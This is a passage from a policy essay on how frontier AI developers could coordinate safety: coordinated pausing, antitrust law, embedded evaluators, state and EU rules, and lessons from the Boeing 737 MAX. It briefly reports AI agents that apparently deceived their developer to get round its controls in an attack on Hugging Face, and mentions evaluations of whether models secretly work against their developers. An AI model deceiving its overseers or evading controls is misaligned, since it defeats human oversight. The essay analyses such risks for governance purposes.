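Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2023) proposes a more definite arrangement.

1. Developers, or outside testers, check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software or manipulating people.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to any that are already in use, and stops publishing related research.
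3. The other developers learn of the failure from the developer itself, from a public notice or from a third party. They then pause work on similar models of their own.
4. The developer contains the model, guards it against theft, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Step 3 is the one that bears on competition. A developer that finds a fault and stops alone loses ground to its competitors, which gives it a reason to test less thoroughly. If developers of similar models all stop too, it keeps its competitive position and has less to lose from honest testing. No such step existed in August 2026. OpenAI paused after the break-in, but other developers with similar agents could decide for themselves whether to pause.

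Alaga and Schuett do not define which models count as similar, and every rival would have an interest in arguing that its own models were not. They also do not say how badly a model must fail to trigger a pause. The threshold has to be high because pausing a whole industry is drastic, but a high threshold may let a dangerous model through. Participants would also have to keep their frontier models closed, because nobody can restrict access to a model once its weights are public.

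The scheme mainly concerns what a model is able to do, whereas the trouble in 2026 was what models did without permission. Alaga and Schuett say that alignment tests could also trigger a pause, but leave the details to later work. They also cite a survey of 51 experts, in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

### The obstacle in competition law

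US law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to stop developing products, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might put a joint pause in this category. The legal risk varies across the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett describe.

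| Version | What makes a developer pause | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Formal agreement | A promise to the other developers | High, because it openly limits supply |
| Shared auditor | Its separate contract with an auditor who tests everyone's models | Intermediate, because one developer's failure still stops another's product |
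| Law | A legal duty | Largely none, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

Rivals are more likely to keep to a pause if they have written commitments, a duty to notify, verification and penalties for cheating, because these help them trust one another. But a plaintiff would use the same measures to prove that an agreement existed, which makes the pause legally dangerous.

Companies that agree to pause may not be able to defend the agreement in court on safety grounds. In the 1970s a US engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a pause that prevents a catastrophe for people outside the market. But companies would still risk years of litigation,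 damages of three times the loss, and lawsuits from state prosecutors even if the federal government chose not to sue. Those risks are enough to discourage cooperation, even if some agreements would survive in court.

People inside the companies share the concern, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which quotes Anthropic's request that regulators explain which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. The two federal competition authorities have since opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Felstead wants them to say when they would weigh a safety pause on its merits, but opposes a general exemption for AI companies, whose industry is already concentrated enough.

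### From an open letter to a White House accord

Calls for a joint slowdown have a poor record. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead explains that none could be confident the others would follow, which is an example of premise 4.

In June 2026, Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. Then 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter called for the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone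 to do so. Even so, it gave each company some evidence that many of its rivals' employees shared its worries.

On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that developers first admit embedded evaluators, who are independent reviewers with lasting, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their safety standards, and governments would eventually seek international agreements. He also asked for waivers from competition law. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they agreed that a slower pace was needed.

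Agreeing required little of them, and the only matching commitment in these replies was Altman's promise to admit evaluators. He added that companies could start without waiting for an exemption or legislation. Amodei and Altman can both be right, since a company can admit inspectors or publish its own standards without any agreement with a rival, while a joint limit on training would run into the law that Felstead describes.

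On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, AP reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An accord improves on separate promises because every signatory accepts the same duties at the same time. But this one is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and it does not require the companies to slow down. Trump had rejected a slowdown earlier that month.

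The companies have since spoken about each other only in general terms. On the day of Amodei's November essay, OpenAI asked every frontier developer to commit to never building a superintelligence if doing so would mean losing control of it. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI's post set no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

### Whether a joint slowdown would be a cartel

Market leaders that want to limit how fast everyone moves can be suspected of protecting their own position. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that regulating frontier developers, which can afford large legal teams, would let them write the rules and "close the club behind them". Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but insisted that a handful of companies must not control the technology. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally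 Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

A sound safety agreement can make its members richer, just as a cartel does, so neither the companies' profits nor their good intentions are enough to distinguish the two. The difference is the effect on everyone else. In the example of companies A and B, an agreement to fix the assistants raises each company's earnings from 5 to 8 and spares outsiders 12 units of harm. In an ordinary cartel, outsiders pay higher prices and get nothing in return.

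A joint pause is easier to defend against a charge of collusion if it begins with a published test result, ends when the fault is repaired, and someone other than the participating companies decides when to start and end it. An open-ended agreement to go slower, judged by the companies themselves, would be hard to tell from collusion. The charge doesn't fit the delays of 2026 very well, because a cartel needs its members to hold back together, and Google kept releasing models while OpenAI and Anthropic waited.

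### When an industry has policed itself

Self-regulation has often failed under competition. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result.

The best-known success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The US nuclear industry founded it in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives hear how their companies compare with others, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

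Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why companies accepted this. After Three Mile Island, they believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. This is an extreme case of what Askell and colleagues call Shared Downside. The companies also had little to gain over each other by cutting corners, because in the 1980s most were regional monopolies whose prices the states regulated. They could therefore help a neighbouring company run its reactors more safely without losing customers to it.

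Competition came later, when many states opened their electricity markets and companies sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not deteriorate after the sales and improved on some measures. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut for repairs, so an owner that wants to sell more electricity has good reason to maintain it well. An AI company has the opposite incentive when a flattering or overconfident model brings in more users.

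INPO also had a regulator behind it. For years, INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little result. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's criticism carried far more weight after that, and the top executives of the company that ran the plant soon left.

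## Evaluators and auditors from outside the company

INPO told each power company how its plants compared with the other companies' plants. AI developers know much less about one another. A developer may suspect that a rival skipped tests to launch sooner, and a rival that did run the tests has no convincing way to prove that it did. Outside inspection is meant to weaken premise 4, that no actor can be sure its rivals will bear the same cost.

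Companies A and B show how good an inspection has to be. Take the version of the example in which shipping against a careful rival earns 7 instead of 13, so A fixes its assistant if it is more than five-sixths sure that B will do the same. Suppose A starts out 60% sure. An inspector then examines B and reports before A decides. The inspector always clears a careful company, but also clears a careless one with probability *f*. If B passes, A's confidence rises to

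0.6/(0.6 + 0.4*f*).

A's confidence is above five-sixths only if *f* is below 0.3. An inspector who catches three-quarters of careless companies would persuade A to fix its assistant. One who catches 40% would raise A's confidence only to 71%, and A would still ship. A mediocre inspection may therefore have no effect on the race, even if it finds some faults. A's decision depends on its own estimate of *f*, so A will discount a favourable report if B chose the inspector and could edit the report.

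In the original example, A ships even when it is certain that B will be careful. Inspection can help there only if the result has consequences, such as customers leaving a company that fails the inspection.

### Safety effort and capability

An inspector might report that B spent three weeks testing its agent for unauthorised actions and fixed the problems it found. This information about B's safety effort gives A a reason to expect B to be careful. If the inspector instead reported that B's unreleased model was almost as good as A's, A would learn how close the race was, which in the model of Armstrong and colleagues is usually a reason to cut precautions.

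News about companies' safety efforts can also make a race worse. If one company learns that a competitor has dropped its safety tests, it may drop its own. Exposing a company that neglects safety slows the race only if the exposure hurts that company.

Evidence about risk is hard to separate in practice from information that would help competitors. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the non-profit METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

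Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the speedup would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. That worry is reasonable, and it also suits Anthropic commercially. Rivals can learn something about how fast they must move even from the published finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. But the public needs to know this too, because the rate of improvement affects how soon more dangerous systems will arrive.

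### Five ways to find out what a company is doing

Outsiders can test a finished model, audit a company's practices, or work inside the company. They can also learn from incident reports and whistleblowers. The table describes how these checks usually work at AI developers.

| Check | What it can see | Who pays | Who chooses the inspector | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | How a model behaves in tests | Donors or taxpayers, with access from the developer | Usually the developer | The developer decides whether to delay |
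| Independent audit | Records and practices, compared with a standard | The company or donors | Usually the company | A published opinion, or a penalty if the law sets one |
| Embedded evaluators | Work in progress, internal models and staff | The company or donors | The company | A report, after redactions |
| Incident reporting | Failures that the company has noticed | The company | Nobody, since the company reports on itself | An authority may investigate |
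| Protection for employees | Whatever a worried employee knows | The employee bears most of the risk | The employee decides to speak | An authority may investigate |

OpenAI used outside testers before the events of 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their job as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. Testers can do this only for the model they receive. When the UK government's AI Security Institute examined GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the safeguards to address a problem, and the institute could not verify the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the public had only OpenAI's word that the final safeguards worked.

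Testers may also need permission to publish. METR (2026) disclosed that it had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR is funded by donations and accepts no fee for such work, NDTV reports, but developers give it free access to their models, and its work would be much harder without that access.

Auditors can examine the company as well as the model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what METR could disclose.

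METR also reviewed part of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

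Nobody outside Anthropic could have noticed this without access to the private version. But no rule required Anthropic to act on the finding. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its safety framework.

Incident reports cover more than tests do because they come from real use, but a company that reports honestly may look less safe than a rival that reports nothing. Requiring every developer to report removes part of that disadvantage. Confidentiality can also help. For example, US pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details, and they receive some protection from penalties for unintentional violations. Employees are also a valuable source because they may know about a failure that managers decided not to report.

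### How far the companies had let evaluators in by December

Anthropic was the first to act on the promises that Amodei and Altman had made in September. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), it announced that staff from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would observe models during training, speak to employees and check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years on expanding such work.

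Accenture is a questionable choice for an independent evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A damaging report could therefore lose Accenture other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation contract. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

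METR's arrangement with Anthropic gives it more freedom than other evaluators have. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, adds that METR can describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified. By contrast, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

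Outside pressure may have helped shape these terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said the claim did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently shifted.

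OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares their work with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can redact certain categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
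| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI approves which staff it may speak to freely |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

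OpenAI has not yet provided the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complaining that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that in many cases OpenAI gets to approve members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the article's account.

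Transluce says OpenAI's approval of Transluce staff is meant to screen for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. The agreement also has useful protections: Transluce takes no payment, can say publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the deal. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

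thezvi makes a more important objection. None of the four OpenAI assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. They may well uncover dangerous behaviour in OpenAI's models, but a rival deciding whether to trust OpenAI would learn little about how carefully it works. METR's role at Anthropic does include safety practices.

Employees may also hesitate to help evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Nobody outside the company can yet tell which explanation is right, but even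 a justified dismissal could make others cautious.

OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen. It also had little time to produce results by December, since Transluce's six-week pilot was due to start only that month and Apollo's pilot lasts four months. thezvi thinks even Anthropic falls short, because protecting intellectual property makes it expensive and awkward for any developer to give evaluators full employee-like access.

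### What state law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must explain how they assessed catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require them to hire an auditor. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

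Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, would not qualify on that ground. It might qualify on another ground if the agents had deceived their developer to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, has called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Most of what he means by loss of control may therefore not have to be reported.

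SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection does not cover telling outside evaluators, even though embedded evaluation depends on employees being candid with them.

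A published framework is also only as informative as the company makes it. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 while keeping its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and worries that developers will write one document for the law and another for actual use.

Two other California bills deal with inspectors. The original 2025 version of SB 813 proposed that the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers, and that certification give developers a defence against some lawsuits. Certifiers could then compete by lowering their standards, because developers would prefer the least demanding one. The 2025 version of AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. Registration would help expose bad auditors, but it would not by itself stop a company from choosing the most lenient registered auditor.

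Illinois' SB 315 goes further than SB 53 by requiring annual audits of large developers from 2028. An audit that every competitor must undergo supports premise 4 more than one that only careful companies volunteer for. Its value to rivals will still depend on how freely the auditors can investigate and report their findings.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Outside inspection can fail even when the law requires it and the inspector can take the product out of service. The US Federal Aviation Administration had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

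Boeing developed the 737 MAX in response to the A320neo, a version of Airbus's best-selling short-haul aircraft with more efficient engines, which Airbus launched in December 2010. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but when American Airlines, a loyal customer, prepared a large Airbus order in 2011, Boeing chose the quicker option of putting new engines on the existing 737. It also wanted to spare airlines the expense of training pilots in simulators, and promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if such training proved necessary.

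The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, a false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf did much of the certification work. In the final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee, published in 2020, the committee's Democratic majority called this an inherent conflict of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied reported undue pressure. One authorised employee knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft on which an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work, and did not tell the FAA.

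Important information also failed to reach the FAA officials who needed it. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing did not share this with the FAA. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities had concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

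Some inquiries blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its process and that delegation was sound in principle. Both views can be right. Manufacturers' engineers know their aircraft best, but a system that relies on them works only while they can report bad news safely. After the crashes, Congress gave the FAA a say over each authorised employee, created penalties for managers who interfere with them, and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

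It is harder to say how much competition contributed to this. The House committee lists pressure to compete with the A320neo among its main findings. Without Airbus, Boeing would have had less reason to hurry or to promise cheap training, though a monopolist might still have chosen a cheap redesign. Boeing's managers accepted a process that made it easier to miss the danger, but they did not knowingly accept two crashes.

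The FAA's conduct between the two crashes is closer to toleration. In December 2018 its staff estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a second one crashed three months later. The FAA had the information and the authority to ground the aircraft, but it had no rule set in advance for how high the estimate had to be before it should do so.

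The case suggests that inspectors should not depend on the company they inspect for their jobs or income, and should learn of changes to a system without waiting for the company to mention them. Employees should be able to speak to them without fear. Serious findings should have consequences set in advance, up to and including a block on release. METR's arrangement with Anthropic partly meets these conditions, because METR takes no fee and staff may talk to it. But Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement, and neither company has said that a bad report would automatically stop anything.

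### Knowledge and trade secrets

Developers can fairly reply that their own staff understand their systems better than outsiders do. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports this point. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Mother Jones reports that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' conclusions were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

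Part of this gap came from the access. Reuters reports that OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the third visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps. The researchers praised the access they eventually received, but said that when deciding what to write and redact, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in future. Unlike more expertise, a legal right of entry would remove that concern, because inspectors would no longer need an invitation.

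The worry about trade secrets is also legitimate. An evaluator who learns how one developer trains its models faster could take the method to a rival, which would hurt the first company and might speed up the race. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Those inspectors see commercial secrets and face legal penalties for leaking them. Evaluators can similarly work on company premises and report publicly whether a developer ran its tests and acted on the results, without revealing how it trains its models. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version.

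This works less well when the secret is evidence of danger, as with the causes of Anthropic's acceleration. Someone independent then has to read the full version, and it helps if the same person can read a competitor's. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would make leaks less likely, but fewer people could judge whether two rivals were taking the same care.

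## Laws, penalties and liability that bind every competitor

An outside inspector can report that a company skipped its safety tests, but the company may ship anyway. A law can penalize any company found to have skipped them. Suppose a law requires companies A and B to fix their assistants before they ship. Each still pays 2 for the repair, so the safety cost in premise 2 remains. But neither loses customers by making the repair, because its competitor has to make it too and can't launch sooner.

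A legal penalty works only if both companies expect the authorities to enforce it. Shipping with the fault earns 5 more than fixing it, whatever the rival does, so the expected penalty must be above 5. If the authorities catch half of all violations, the penalty itself must be above 10. Light penalties could be enough if customers already punish a company that rushes ahead of a careful rival, because each company will then fix the fault if it is confident enough that its rival will obey the law.

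### How strong enforcement has to be

In the race model of Han and colleagues, a company caught doing unsafe work loses only sales, which matter little in a short race. Their example of a short race has a 50% risk of a setback. Even if unsafe work is always discovered, a careless company's earnings against a safe rival and an unsafe one total 112.5 per round, compared with 54 for a careful company. The result for a short race is the same if a company that is caught loses its sales in every later round, because it can still win the prize.

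A stronger penalty would have to reach the prize itself. The following illustration uses Han and colleagues' payoffs, but the penalty is an addition to their model. Suppose an authority bars an unsafe company from the prize with probability *q*. The careful company's total is still *B*/(2*W*), and the careless company's total becomes

(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) × 3*sB*/(2*W*).

Safe development therefore spreads when 3*s*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) is below 1. If *s* is 1.5 and the risk of a setback, *p*, is 0.5, then *q* must be above about 0.56. The table gives the minimum *q* for other levels of risk, and for races between five companies.

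| Risk of a setback (*p*) | Minimum *q*, two companies | Minimum *q*, five companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.81 |

Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to be much more reliable when there are more competitors, and stricter when unsafe work is less likely to backfire on the company that does it. In practice, *q* is the chance that an inspector finds a violation multiplied by the chance that the authority then acts. If each is 75%, *q* is just over 0.56, which is barely enough for two companies at a risk of 0.5.

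The illustration may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that nobody gets the prize a barred company would have won. In a real market, the barred company's customers would probably go to a rival. If the rival took the whole prize unless it was also barred, *q* would only have to exceed one-third for two companies at the same risk. Careful companies would then gain from enforcement against careless ones and have a reason to report them.

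### Fines and the power to block a model

A fine can also deter a company, but only if it is large compared with the prize. In the same two-company race, with *p* at 0.5, the expected fine must be above 42% of the prize if only companies that escape a setback can pay. If the authorities find fewer than about 42% of violations, the fine itself would have to be larger than the prize.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of €1.5 billion. In the illustration, that would deter it only if the prize was worth less than about €3.6 billion. Companies racing to build the most powerful AI expect far more. Anthropic's stock market listing in November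 raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

The Act also lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a model's risks, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall it from that market. This power is stronger than a fine because it takes away some of the advantage that the company gained by hurrying, but it affects only the European part of the prize. If Europe made up a quarter of the prize, a company certain to be excluded from Europe would lose 25% of the prize, well short of the 56% in the illustration.

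New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 set these limits at $10 million and $30 million. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $3 million penalty is at most about two days' revenue. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

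These state penalties are too small to change how developers compete, but the laws were mainly meant to make them disclose information. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that Anthropic had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form AI's risks would take. By 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft, with mandatory tests and government power to block or reverse a release.

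A power to block a model deters companies only if they believe officials will use it. Grounding an aircraft or recalling a popular chatbot disrupts many customers, so officials may hesitate, as the FAA did between the two 737 MAX crashes. Smaller steps, such as limiting a model to a few customers until it passes a test, may be a more credible threat. Officials could also use the power for political ends. Amodei therefore wanted to limit it to the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three, and to add safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

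A company blocked from releasing an unsafe model could still use it internally to develop the next one, and so keep most of its lead.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, extended his June proposal to what happens inside companies. The essay, which also announced Anthropic's delay in training its next model, sets out five principles for a US law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them in some detail:

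- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to report serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or licensed third party would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to give outside evaluators employee-like access.
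- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- **Pacing the frontier.** An agency would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that passed them without matching improvements in safety.

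The last principle could have been a limit on computing power, which would probably be easier to check. Amodei prefers capability thresholds because they tie the pace to safety, but he leaves the agency to set the thresholds later, even though they are the most important numbers in the proposal.

The waiting period is the most specific new idea. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* points out that the proposed wait is much longer than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. The argument about competition would predict this difference, because a legal wait delays every rival too. If new models kept arriving about 48 days apart, as Anthropic's did in the autumn, a 60-to-90-day wait would always keep capabilities researchers one or two models behind the latest.

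Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He assumes for the sake of argument that only six more generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Over six generations, waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days to about 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models would keep working. A legal wait would therefore add meaningful time, but hardly enough to solve a problem that turned out to need decades of research.

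thezvi doubts that the first two principles would have much effect on a reluctant company. He can't see how a law could specify a risk report that such a company could not game. Frontier developers already test their models before release, so requiring tests changes little unless a failure has consequences. This objection is strongest against reports that nobody has to act on. Amodei's power to block training and internal use would supply a consequence, provided that the agency had enough expertise and independence to use it.

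Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day. It proposes two shared standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). One would limit how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and the limit could rise as safety methods and human capabilities improve. The other would require developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing.

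OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Models with lower perplexity are generally more capable, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, UA.News reports. So a regulator would need to give every company the same hidden test text and adjust for how each model divides text into pieces. A model could also be more dangerous than its predecessor without predicting text any better, for example because its developer had trained it to act on its own for longer.

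OpenAI's reasons for wanting shared standards fit premise 4. It said it had paused work on its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards would let progress continue without "putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". OpenAI is describing its own sacrifice and didn't quantify it, but Amodei and Altman both say a single company can't solve the problem. According to UA.News, Amodei wants Congress to enforce the rules, while OpenAI leaves enforcement open.

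### What Congress might pass

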